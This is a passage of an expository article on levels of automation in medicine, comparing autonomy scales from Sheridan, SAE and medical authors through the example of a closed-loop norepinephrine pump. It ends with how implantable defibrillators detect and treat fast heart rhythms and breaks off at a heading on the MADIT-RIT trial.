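# Levels of automation in medicine, and the clinician as supervisor of an autonomous device

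## Operating a device and supervising one

A level of automation is a step on a scale that ranks how a person and a machine divide a task. Medical authors often call it a "level of autonomy". An early, widely copied scale came from work on undersea robots, and the best-known one today describes cars. Medicine has borrowed from both because some medical devices now decide as well as act. An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart with no clinician in the room, and an insulin pump sets its own dose. With each step up the scale, the clinician operates the device less and supervises it more. Supervising is harder than it sounds, for reasons a psychologist had published by 1983.

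### One pump, from manual to automatic

An infusion pump in intensive care may deliver norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, into a patient's vein at a set rate. A nurse who controls the pump by hand reads the patient's blood pressure on the bedside monitor, judges whether a sudden fall is real or the patient merely moved an arm, chooses a new rate and enters it. The pump runs at that rate until she changes it. She is the pump's operator, the person whose continuous or step-by-step commands make a device act.

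The nurse's work consists of four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and the pump can take over each of them. When connected to the catheter in the patient's artery, the pump gathers the pressure readings itself. Software analyses them by discarding false readings and computing a trend. A more advanced version also selects the action, for example by calculating that 6 millilitres an hour would bring the pressure back to target and displaying that figure. If the pump can also change the rate, the nurse no longer has to enter it. The pump is then performing closed-loop control, measuring a bodily variable and adjusting treatment to hold that variable at a target.

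The nurse still enters the target pressure and a ceiling on the rate, watches the patient, and can switch the pump back to manual. She is now a supervisor, the person who sets goals and limits for a device that acts by itself, who watches or reviews it, and who steps in when needed. The pump has become an autonomous device, one that decides and acts (or reports) on a stated task without a person approving each decision. It is autonomous only in the task of holding a pressure, and does not choose the drug or the target.

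Engineers describe the nurse's position relative to the "loop" of measuring, deciding and acting. If the pump displays a new rate and waits for her to press a button, she is in the loop, because she approves each decision. If it changes the rate while she watches with a stop button in reach, she is on the loop. If it changes the rate forty times overnight while she looks after someone else, she is out of the loop, because she has no part in the decisions while the pump makes them. If she reads the log in the morning, she is doing retrospective review, which means checking all or a sample of a device's decisions after they have taken effect.

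Any such pump also has operating conditions, meaning the patients, settings and tasks for which someone has shown it to work. For example, the manufacturer may have tested it on adults with an arterial catheter but never on children. The fallback is what happens, and who acts, when something fails, such as when the catheter clots and the readings become meaningless. The pump might sound an alarm and hold its last rate until the takeover, the moment when the nurse resumes control.

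### Supervisory control and the ten-level scale

The idea that running an automatic machine is a kind of management comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, he compared the person running the machine to a boss with a human subordinate. Under this arrangement, which he called supervisory control, the person gives the machine goals, constraints, plans and orders, and receives reports of progress and difficulty, with raw sensor data on request. The machine does the task using those instructions and its own sensing.

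In the late 1970s, a person supervising an experimental robot arm at MIT could store a program for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a preset resistance, the nut was still on the thread and the arm turned it again. Once the nut was free, the arm handed control back. The person could interrupt at any point by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. Taking over was awkward even in this simple set-up, because the control stick and the arm had drifted into different positions by then and the person had to deal with the mismatch before going on.

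In *Automation*, Sheridan divided supervision into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Other versions of the list have five duties because they include diagnosis in the adjacent ones. For the nurse, planning means choosing a target pressure and limits, and programming means entering them. She monitors the patient and the pump, finds out why the pressure is swinging, and intervenes if necessary. Intervening is the only one of these duties that resembles her work as an operator. She might also learn that the pump overshoots whenever colleagues turn the patient, and set a lower ceiling next time.

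Supervised devices also differ in how much they do before the supervisor has a say. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) divided this range into ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They objected to the habit of calling systems either automated or not.

| Level | What the machine does | The pump at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The nurse works out the rate and enters it |
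| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every permitted rate |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists three suitable rates |
| 4 | Recommends one | Displays "6 ml an hour" |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Changes the rate when the nurse presses "accept" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Changes the rate after 30 seconds unless she presses "cancel" |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | Changes the rate and sends her a message |
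| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | Changes the rate and keeps a log she can open |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if the machine so decides | Sends a message only for changes its software ranks as large |
| 10 | Acts without consulting or informing anyone | Changes the rate and reports nothing |

The middle of the table matters most. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* (Lopes, Faria and Santos, 2024) restates the scale for hospital software, and in that version too a person must approve an action at Level 5, may veto it within a time limit at Level 6, and from Level 7 upward learns of it afterwards, if at all. If a nurse is busy at another bed and does not respond, the device changes the rate at Level 6 but not at Level 5.

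Levels 1 to 5 put the clinician in the loop, and Level 6 puts her on the loop. Level 7 is less clear, because the device tells her only after it has acted, and whether she still has any control then depends on the treatment. She can reverse a change of infusion rate within a minute or so, but she can't reverse an electric shock.

### Why one ladder was not enough

Sheridan and Verplank never meant their ten levels to tell designers which level to pick, though critics complained about the lack of guidance. Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken the list. A more serious objection is that the levels deal mostly with choosing and acting, and cover little of the information gathering and analysis that come before.

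In their review, Lopes and colleagues graded the healthcare software in 43 published studies on the ten levels. Forecasting software mostly scored high, while software that recommends what to do tended to score low because it left the decision to its users. This ranking is odd if the scale measures who is in charge, because a forecast doesn't make a decision. The most likely explanation is that forecasting software runs from start to finish without human intervention, and a single number cannot show that it does all of the analysis but makes none of the decisions.

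Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore gave each of the four functions its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. This revised Sheridan's own earlier scale and gave a device a profile instead of a single rank. The pump that reads the artery, computes a trend and only displays it scores high on gathering and analysis and low on the rest. An ordinary programmable pump has the opposite profile, because it carries out a dosing schedule typed in by the nurse but senses nothing about the patient. The two pumps expose the nurse to different mistakes, though both could be called "partly automated". She may believe a false reading on the first, or type a wrong number into the second, which will deliver exactly what she typed.

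The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted them to consider how a given profile would affect the human's performance before considering reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They put human performance first because automating part of a person's work also changes the work that remains.

### The driving scale

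Despite this, the best-known scale is another single ladder. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016, from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its six levels run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), and the medical scales are modeled on it. The levels differ in who has which role in the driving and who provides the fallback. An earlier edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), defines fallback as any response to a system failure, or to the car leaving the conditions its system was designed for, that either keeps the car driving or brings it to a "minimal risk condition". SAE calls the conditions a system was designed for its operational design domain.

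At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels the driver must watch the road throughout and, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, be ready to take control at any time, with or without warning. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its domain, including watching the road. The driver may look away but must take over when the system issues a request. A Level 4 system provides its own fallback, so it needs no such driver within its domain. A Level 5 system provides its own fallback wherever a human could drive.

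A nurse with a Level 2 pump has to keep watching the patient's blood pressure. With a Level 3 pump, she can go to the next bed, provided that she comes back when the alarm sounds. Level 4 is harder to apply because some treatments have no safe default. A car in trouble can usually pull over and stop, but a pump that stops delivering norepinephrine may itself cause a dangerous fall in pressure, and holding the last rate is only a guess.

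SAE International's standard excludes systems that intervene only momentarily, such as automatic emergency braking, because they do not change the driver's role. By the same reasoning, a pump whose only automatic action is to stop when it detects air in the tubing would not count as automated. The standard also defines roles by what the design expects, so a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A level therefore describes what the designer assumes the person will do, which may differ from what the person actually does.

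Level 3 matters financially because the manufacturer is liable from that level upward. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's 7 Series facelift, and Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own from two models. Buyers had paid €6,000 to €7,000 for systems that, until recently, worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. The companies are pulling back because of cost, weak demand and slow regulation, so their decisions are poor evidence on whether drivers can take over safely. Even at Levels 4 and 5, people still support the vehicles remotely. In August, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, issued guidance on training these remote assistants, which covers recurrent training and the assistants' well-being (AVSC, 2026).

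### What automation leaves for the person

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision is hard. It is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge used "operator" for anyone in the control room, but most of the people she had in mind were supervisors.

Her argument begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates whatever he can. This leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that amounts to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

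Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing back. Someone who has spent years watching a controller may perform like an inexperienced operator again. Knowledge of the process also fades, and Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills the next generation would never acquire. The person taking over also doesn't know the current state of the process. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency doesn't allow time for this. The process is probably malfunctioning by then too, so someone whose skills have faded has to do a harder job than usual.

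Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Worse, the plant's owners installed the computer because it makes decisions better or faster than a person, so the operator cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

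The readings a supervisor watches may look acceptable for too long. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for it. If a patient were slowly bleeding, a pump that adjusts norepinephrine automatically would raise the rate a little at a time, and the blood pressure on the monitor would stay on target until the pump reached its maximum rate. A nurse adjusting the rate by hand would have noticed that she kept having to turn it up.

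Bainbridge supported her argument with studies and examples, but she did not measure how often takeovers fail, and what holds in a chemical plant may not hold in intensive care. Experimenters have since tested much of the argument on clinicians and other supervisors, using three main terms. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Complacency is checking a machine too little because it is usually right. Deskilling is losing a skill because the machine now does the task.

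Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong and on whether anyone can safely switch the process off. If the process can be stopped easily and with little loss, the machine should stop itself. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response will do, and if nobody can build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought that the process should not be built. In intermediate cases, such as an aircraft in flight or a patient who depends on an infusion, a person has to keep things steady while finding out what is wrong. Trained responses can give that person more time, but they require frequent practice, either on a simulator or in a period of manual control on every shift. Supervisors need the most practice of this kind where the automation works best, because they get almost none on the job when the machine almost never fails.

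## The scales of autonomy used in medicine

In 2017 medical robots had no equivalent of the SAE levels for cars, so Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in a two-page editorial, *Medical robotics*. The proposal grew out of discussions at a meeting in February 2016, and most of its twelve authors worked on medical robots. They offered the levels as "one possible framework" and hoped to start a discussion.

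Surgeons, dentists and computer scientists now have their own scales of autonomy, while standards bodies and regulators have divided autonomy in other ways. These schemes often classify the same device differently, and most define the clinician's role less clearly than the machine's.

### Yang's six levels

| Level | What the robot does | What the person does | The authors' example |
|---|---|---|---|
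| 0, no autonomy | Follows commands | Makes every movement | A remotely operated surgical robot |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or steadies the movement | Keeps continuous control | A surgical robot with "virtual fixtures", limits on where the instrument can go |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task by itself | Starts the task, monitors it and intervenes as needed | A robot that sews a running suture where the surgeon has indicated |
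| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies and performs the task | Selects a strategy, or approves the robot's choice | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | A robot capable of every procedure that a general surgeon performs |

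Level 0 includes some sophisticated machines. A surgical robot may shrink a five-millimetre movement of the surgeon's hand to one millimetre at the tip of the instrument, but Yang and colleagues count it as having no autonomy, because it makes the movement she wanted. At Level 1 the surgeon holds the controls the whole time, but the robot also contributes something of its own, such as resistance when she steers toward tissue she has marked as off limits.

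Between Levels 1 and 2, the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete, and she becomes a supervisor instead of an operator. At Level 2, she shows the robot where a line of stitches should go, and it sews them while she watches.

Levels 3 and 4 concern planning more than movement. A Level 3 robot plans how to do the task, and a person chooses among its plans or approves the one it has chosen. A Level 4 robot also makes medical decisions. Yang and colleagues thought some devices had already reached Level 3, and described the robotic surgeon of Level 5 as "in the realm of science fiction".

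They also expected specialists' work to shift toward diagnosis and decision-making as robots improved, and thought surgeons' dexterity might decline. This forecast fits Levels 2 and 3 better than Level 4, where the robot also makes decisions.

### Who is watching at Level 3

The clinician's supervisory role shrinks from Level 2 to Level 3, then grows again at Level 4. At Level 2, the surgeon monitors the robot. At Level 3, according to Yang and colleagues, a surgical robot can work "without close oversight". At Level 4, a doctor's supervision is part of the definition. A hospital that replaced a Level 3 robot with a Level 4 one would apparently have to supervise the more capable machine more closely.

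The clinician presumably supervises different things at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 she has already approved the plan, so she can leave the robot to carry it out. At Level 4 nobody has approved the plan, so a doctor has to check the robot's decisions as well as how it carries them out. But Yang and colleagues don't say this explicitly, and their comparison with a resident (a surgeon in training) doesn't settle how close the supervision should be. A senior surgeon may stand at the table throughout a resident's operation or be down the corridor, depending on the resident.

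The artificial leg makes Level 3 harder to understand. The definition requires a person to choose or approve a strategy, but the wearer does neither, because the leg adjusts without their direct attention. The wearer is also the patient, so the example includes no clinician.

Level 3 also differs from the driving level it resembles, in which the driver takes over on request. In Yang's version, the person approves the plan at the start, and the definition doesn't mention a request to take over. The driving levels specify who provides the fallback, but Yang's Levels 3 and 4 do not. If a robot met unexpected bleeding halfway through an approved plan, it could stop, call the surgeon or try to deal with the bleeding itself.

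*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) fills part of this gap with a similar six-level scale for surgical robots. At Level 2, the surgeon has to recognise adverse events and deal with them. From Level 3 upward, the robot must recognise them itself and then either solve the problem or request a handover, which is much closer to the driving scale. Level 3 is confusingly named "supervised autonomy", although the robot relies less on its supervisor there than at Level 2.

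The border between Levels 3 and 4 could matter in law. Yang and colleagues argued that a robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, is practising medicine as well as being a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices but not the practice of medicine. As one solution, they suggested that the FDA certify the design of a robotic surgeon and the medical profession license it, as it licenses human surgeons.

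The closed-loop norepinephrine pump could fit Level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how the definitions are read. The nurse starts it on one specific task, holding a blood pressure, which makes it Level 2. It then adjusts the rate without her direct attention, like the artificial leg, which suggests Level 3. It also sets the dose of a powerful drug for a critically ill patient. If that is a medical decision, as most clinicians would presumably say, the pump belongs at Level 4.

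### Rating the functions separately

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, took a different approach in its 2017 technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1. As Nagy and Haidegger describe it, the report defines a medical device's degree of autonomy as a taxonomy based on the properties and capabilities "related to autonomy". This is close to circular, but the report also recommends breaking autonomy down into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. An assessor can then determine whether the machine or a person performs each function.

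If the pump's software lists three rates and the nurse taps one, the machine generates the options and the nurse selects. The four-function model of Parasuraman and colleagues combines both steps into one function, choosing an action. Separating them is useful because a person selecting from a machine's list can only choose well if the list includes a good option. If the software mistakes a kinked catheter for falling blood pressure, all three rates may be too high, leaving the nurse with the final choice but no correct rate to choose.

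Nagy and Haidegger wanted a scheme that would distinguish between machines that perform the same functions under very different conditions. They adapted one that a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had developed for unmanned systems such as drones. The original scheme scores a system from 1 to 10 on its independence from humans, the complexity of its environment and the complexity of its mission. In the surgical version, a robot has an autonomy level from 0 to 5 and two further scores from 1 to 5.

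One of these scores covers the environment, from plastic training models to living tissue that moves and changes shape. The other covers the task, from moving pegs around a practice board to stopping acute bleeding. A robot that moves pegs by itself and one that stitches a living bowel by itself could have the same autonomy level but very different scores for environment and task.

The American Medical Association has another set of classes in Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), its code set for billing medical services. Appendix S of CPT classifies AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides the autonomous class into three levels.

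### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to generate text, images or audio. It proposes rating each function of such a device on a grid with two axes. One axis ranks how independently the function acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four steps on this axis: giving non-directive information, directing someone toward an action, taking action under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other axis ranks the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

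The second axis separates functions that have the same level of autonomy. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high, as does advice on adjusting a dose of basal insulin, although the software only gives information in all three cases. The grid also distinguishes between functions that act by themselves. For example, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat may carry a different risk from software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

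Under the FDA staff's approach, a manufacturer cannot make a recommendation count as less directive by adding a line that tells the user to talk to a doctor, Innolitics reports. Functions aimed at patients may also count as riskier than those aimed at professionals, because patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong output, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The person's competence is part of Yang's scale only at Level 4, which calls for a "qualified doctor".

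Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, compares the grid to ISO 14971, a standard for managing medical device risks that considers both the probability and the severity of harm. She argues that harm becomes more probable as a function becomes more independent, because there is less oversight. This holds only if overseers catch errors. Bainbridge's argument gives some reason to doubt that they do, since a nurse who has watched a pump run faultlessly for six months may barely check it. Supervised action might then be hardly safer than unsupervised action, even though it is one step lower on the axis.

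The supervised step is also narrow. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it as action under continuous clinician supervision. A nurse who checks the pump between other patients is not supervising it continuously, but the pump is not working entirely alone either.

The FDA states that the paper is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance, so none of this is binding yet. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client note from the law firm Covington, points out that the paper does not settle which generative software counts as a medical device. It is also unclear how much scrutiny each region of the grid would attract and how the grid relates to the FDA's three existing risk classes.

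The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports the two-axis structure but asks the FDA to refine it.

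### The same machine at different levels

Raters disagree even about machines that hospitals have used for years. In *Surgery 4.0*, a perspective on a French initiative to modernise operating rooms, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put remote-controlled surgery at Level 1 of a six-level scale and describe it as entirely under the surgeon's control. Yang and colleagues had put such robots at Level 0 because the surgeon controls them entirely.

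The gap is wider for laser eye surgery, which Gumbs and colleagues place at Level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, then supervises while the lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. By Yang's definitions this looks more like Level 2, because a person specifies the task and a supervised machine carries it out, as with the running suture. A person also decides whether the patient needs surgery and what correction to make.

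Gumbs and colleagues look at whether a hand or a machine carries out the steps that alter tissue, and they count a machine as autonomous even if it only follows a program. Yang's Level 4 depends instead on who makes the medical decisions. A laser does nearly all of the work on the tissue but makes almost none of the decisions, so its level depends on which criterion the rater uses.

Level 5 has the same ambiguity. Gumbs and colleagues describe pacemakers and implantable defibrillators as "level 5 in all but name", because these devices sense, decide and act for years with no clinician in the loop. Yang and colleagues reserve Level 5 for a machine that can replace a general surgeon. Level 5 could therefore mean either devices already routine in cardiology or a machine that does not yet exist.

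*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) uses Level 5 in yet another sense, to mean full autonomy within a highly restricted setting. Its example is a hypothetical mobile unit that diagnoses patients in remote places and gives them simple treatment. On the SAE scale, a system confined to certain conditions can be Level 4 at most.

Shujaat puts robots for dental implants at Level 3, but Gumbs and colleagues put robots that mill bone for orthopaedic implants at Level 4. In both cases a clinician approves a plan and the robot follows it. Shujaat's category includes both robots that guide the dentist and robots that carry out a step, which may explain part of the difference.

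Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to find and classify AI-related trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The search had found 8,532 trials by the end of April 2026. Rokach gave each trial an autonomy level from 1 to 4. Level 1 software runs silently and does not influence care. Level 2 software advises, and Level 3 software is part of the workflow, for example by placing orders or changing which patients are seen first. Level 4 systems, which were the subject of 184 trials, adjust treatment without a person having to review each decision.

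Each trial also received one of five stages of maturity. Rokach defined the last stage, semi-autonomous clinical operation, by reference to Level 4 of the autonomy scale, so the number of trials in that stage should have matched the number at Level 4. Only 6 trials were in the last stage. In endocrinology, the specialty that treats diabetes, that stage included three artificial pancreas systems (devices that measure blood sugar and deliver insulin accordingly), while the autonomy coding included 125 trials of closed-loop glucose control. Semi-autonomous systems account for 0.07% of the trials under the maturity coding and 2.2% under the autonomy coding.

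Rokach attributes the difference between the two figures to inconsistent wording in the registry and prefers the larger one. The larger figure is probably more accurate, since a device that sets insulin doses by itself clearly meets the definition. Rokach's explanation is less convincing, because both codings used the same registry entries, so the models must have applied the two categories differently.

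The categories also overlap. Level 2, the advisory level, has a subclass for software whose output triggers a clinical action without mandatory human review, which is hard to distinguish from Level 4. The groups Rokach lists within the 184 trials add up to only about 165. The analysis also ranks ear, nose and throat medicine as the largest specialty, well ahead of cancer, which would surprise most doctors. The preprint has a single author and is best used as a rough guide to where closed-loop devices are under trial, and as a warning about counting them by label.

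### One pump on seven scales

In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 300 studies of AI agents, mainly for medical imaging, and proposed three levels of autonomy. At the assisted level, the clinician confirms every decision. At the cooperative level, the agent breaks down a task and uses software tools, and the clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them. At the fully autonomous level, the agent runs a whole workflow and calls a human only for exceptions. They believe that no current system fully reaches this last level.

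The table below applies seven schemes to the norepinephrine pump in its closed-loop form. In this example, the nurse has gone to the next bed, and the pump will sound an alarm if it loses the pressure reading. Several schemes are for other kinds of device, such as surgical robots or dental software, so some placements are by analogy.

| Scheme | The pump's place | The nurse's part | What remains open |
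|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Level 2, 3 or 4 of 0–5 | Monitors at Level 2, approves a plan at Level 3; a doctor supervises at Level 4 | Who acts if the catheter clots |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | The pump generates, selects and executes; both monitor | Shares one function of the four | How much harm a wrong rate would do |
| Nagy and Haidegger | Autonomy Level 3 of 0–5, because the pump detects the fault and asks for a handover | Responds to the request | How quickly she must respond |
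| Rokach | Level 4 of 1–4 | Need not review each change | Whether she is watching at all |
| Zhu and colleagues | Above Level 2, short of Level 3 | Neither reviews each action nor hands over a whole workflow | Everything about a device of this kind |
| Shujaat | Level 3 of 0–5 for setting the rate | Authorises the task, monitors it and can interrupt | How long she has to interrupt |
| FDA discussion paper | Between supervised and fully autonomous action, toward the severe end | Supervises, though not continuously | What intermittent supervision counts as |

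Rokach's placement of the pump is the most certain, because trials of closed-loop control of vasopressors (norepinephrine and similar drugs) are among the 184. It is also the least informative about the nurse, because the pump would be at the same level whether she sat beside it all night or read the log in the morning. Zhu and colleagues' three-level scale has no place for the pump, because it jumps from a clinician who reviews everything in advance to an agent that runs an entire workflow. Many closed-loop devices would fall into the same gap.

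### Whether one number is enough

Yang and colleagues conceded some of the criticism of their own scale, noting that Level 3 can mean very different things, technically and legally, for a robot that helps at home and for a surgical robot. Medicine, unlike driving, has a "practically limitless" range of tasks, environments and risks.

A more serious objection is that a single level does not show who holds authority. It combines what the machine can do with what people allow it to do, and either can change without the other. If a hospital starts requiring nurses to approve every change of rate, the pump's software is as capable as before, but the authority to change the dose has moved back to the nurse.

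*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots in clinical care, treats autonomy as a property of the people, software and robot working together. The clinician's jobs include choosing the appropriate level for a task. Wu and colleagues also want roles clear enough to show who started the task, who approved any escalation, who performed a rescue and who remained accountable. A nurse or a court would find those four names more useful than knowing that a pump was at Level 3.

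Shujaat tries to fix the scale with a dental framework that rates separate functions instead of whole devices, so an implant system could be at Level 2 for planning and Level 3 for drilling. Rating functions is an improvement. The framework also describes every level on five dimensions, including the authority the dentist has delegated and the oversight the function requires.

The five dimensions add less information than they seem to, because the framework gives each level a typical value for all of them. Risk, for example, rises from "minimal" at Level 0 to "very high" at Level 5. Yet Shujaat also observes that planning orthodontic aligners and cutting bone carry quite different risks at a similar level of autonomy. Shujaat describes the pattern as a general trend, not a strict rule, and acknowledges that the framework has had no empirical validation.

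Gumbs and colleagues defend giving every device a level. In their view, an operating room is safe only when people have named, evaluated and governed the level of autonomy of every tool in it. They argue that medicine accepted autonomous devices in several specialties without calling them autonomous, and that it should now decide openly where each technology belongs. A level suits this purpose because a manufacturer can declare it in one word and a regulator can revise it later.

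More detailed schemes are harder to use. Nagy and Haidegger's three scores allow 150 combinations, and assigning a duty to each would take a long time. The FDA's grid is simpler, but Covington notes that manufacturers still cannot tell what testing a given position on it would require.

Gumbs and colleagues also rate operating rooms on a six-level scale, and they track nine dimensions alongside it because a hospital may have sophisticated imaging but no means of learning from its own results. A laser that does all of the cutting but makes none of the decisions is similarly uneven.

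A single scale of autonomy levels is adequate for sorting devices if different people assign the same device to the same level. The disagreements over eye lasers and registered trials suggest that they don't yet. Adding more dimensions to the scale wouldn't solve this by itself, because "supervision" would remain just as vague.

A plain sentence would tell a clinician what to do better than either. For the pump, it might read: "In adults with a working arterial catheter, the pump sets the rate up to the nurse's limit; if it loses the pressure reading, it holds the last rate and sounds an alarm, and a nurse must take over within two minutes." A manufacturer could test whether two minutes is soon enough, and a hospital could work out how many nurses it would need to respond in that time.

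## The implantable defibrillator, which treats with no clinician present

A two-minute deadline for a clinician to take over may suit a blood-pressure pump, but it is too long for an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). This battery-powered device sits under the skin of the chest, with wires called leads running into the heart. It treats two fast rhythms of the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood, so the patient passes out within seconds and will usually die without a shock. Ventricular tachycardia can also kill, but sometimes it causes few symptoms and stops by itself. Either may start while the patient is asleep or in a supermarket, and the ICD has to act before anyone could call for help.

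### From heartbeat to shock

In *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe how their own company's ICDs reach a decision. Other manufacturers use similar terms, but the same setting can work differently in their devices.

An electrode in the right ventricle picks up the electrical signal of each beat. The device filters the signal to avoid counting the heart's electrical recovery as another beat, and it ignores any signal within 135 milliseconds of a beat. It then measures the interval since the previous beat and compares it with a threshold the clinician has programmed. At a threshold of 200 beats a minute, any interval shorter than 300 milliseconds counts as fast.

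One fast interval means little, so the device tracks the last ten. When eight of the ten are fast, it declares an episode and starts a timer, which the clinician has also programmed. If fewer than six are fast, the timer resets. If the timer runs out and the latest interval is still fast, the rhythm has met the criteria for rate and duration. The clinician can set up to three heart-rate zones, each with its own threshold, timer and treatment.

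Atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers (the atria), and exercise can both make the ventricles beat fast, but neither calls for a shock from the ICD. The device can therefore apply tests called discriminators to check whether a fast rhythm comes from the ventricles. One test checks how abruptly the rate rose, because ventricular tachycardia usually starts suddenly, whereas exercise raises the rate gradually. Another checks whether the beats are irregular, as they are in atrial fibrillation. If the ICD has an atrial lead and detects the ventricles beating faster than the atria, it treats the rhythm as ventricular. It can also compare the shape of the signal with a stored template of the patient's normal beat, and by default a 94% match counts as normal.

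Even with the discriminators on, the ICD defaults to treatment. It treats any rhythm that stays fast for long enough unless a discriminator blocks treatment, and an optional second timer can override the block if the fast rate persists.

Treatment usually begins with antitachycardia pacing, short bursts of small electrical pulses that can end a ventricular tachycardia painlessly. If pacing fails, the device charges and delivers a shock.

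At 240 beats a minute, eight beats take two seconds, so with a 2.5-second timer the ICD starts pacing or charging about 4.5 seconds after the rhythm begins. A cardiologist at the bedside would barely have time to recognise the rhythm, let alone approve or veto the treatment. The ICD is at least Level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, because it acts first and reports afterwards.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes letting the patient confirm treatment through a phone app. This could work only for a tachycardia slow enough to leave the patient awake and able to use the phone.

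### What the clinician decides

The clinician first decides who should have an ICD. Many recipients have never had a cardiac arrest and receive the device for primary prevention, because a heart condition puts them at high risk of one. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 such patients, whose ICDs treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. Each year about 3.5% of them received appropriate treatment and 2% received inappropriate treatment, meaning treatment for something other than a ventricular arrhythmia. Since most patients receive no treatment from the device in any given year, the clinician has to weigh the small chance that it will save a patient's life against the small chance that it will deliver a needless shock.

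The clinician programs the thresholds, timers and discriminators, and later reviews what the device records. After an inappropriate shock, the clinician examines the stored signal to find the cause. If atrial fibrillation triggered the shock, a higher threshold, a longer timer or a drug to treat the arrhythmia may prevent another. If a damaged lead was the cause, it may need replacing.

Reprogramming the template test can be delicate. Zanker and colleagues advise setting the required match above the values recorded in the patient's ventricular tachycardias and below those recorded in harmless fast rhythms. If the two sets of values overlap, no setting will separate them, and the clinician has to choose between risking an untreated ventricular tachycardia and risking unnecessary treatment of a harmless rhythm.

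### The MADIT-RIT trial

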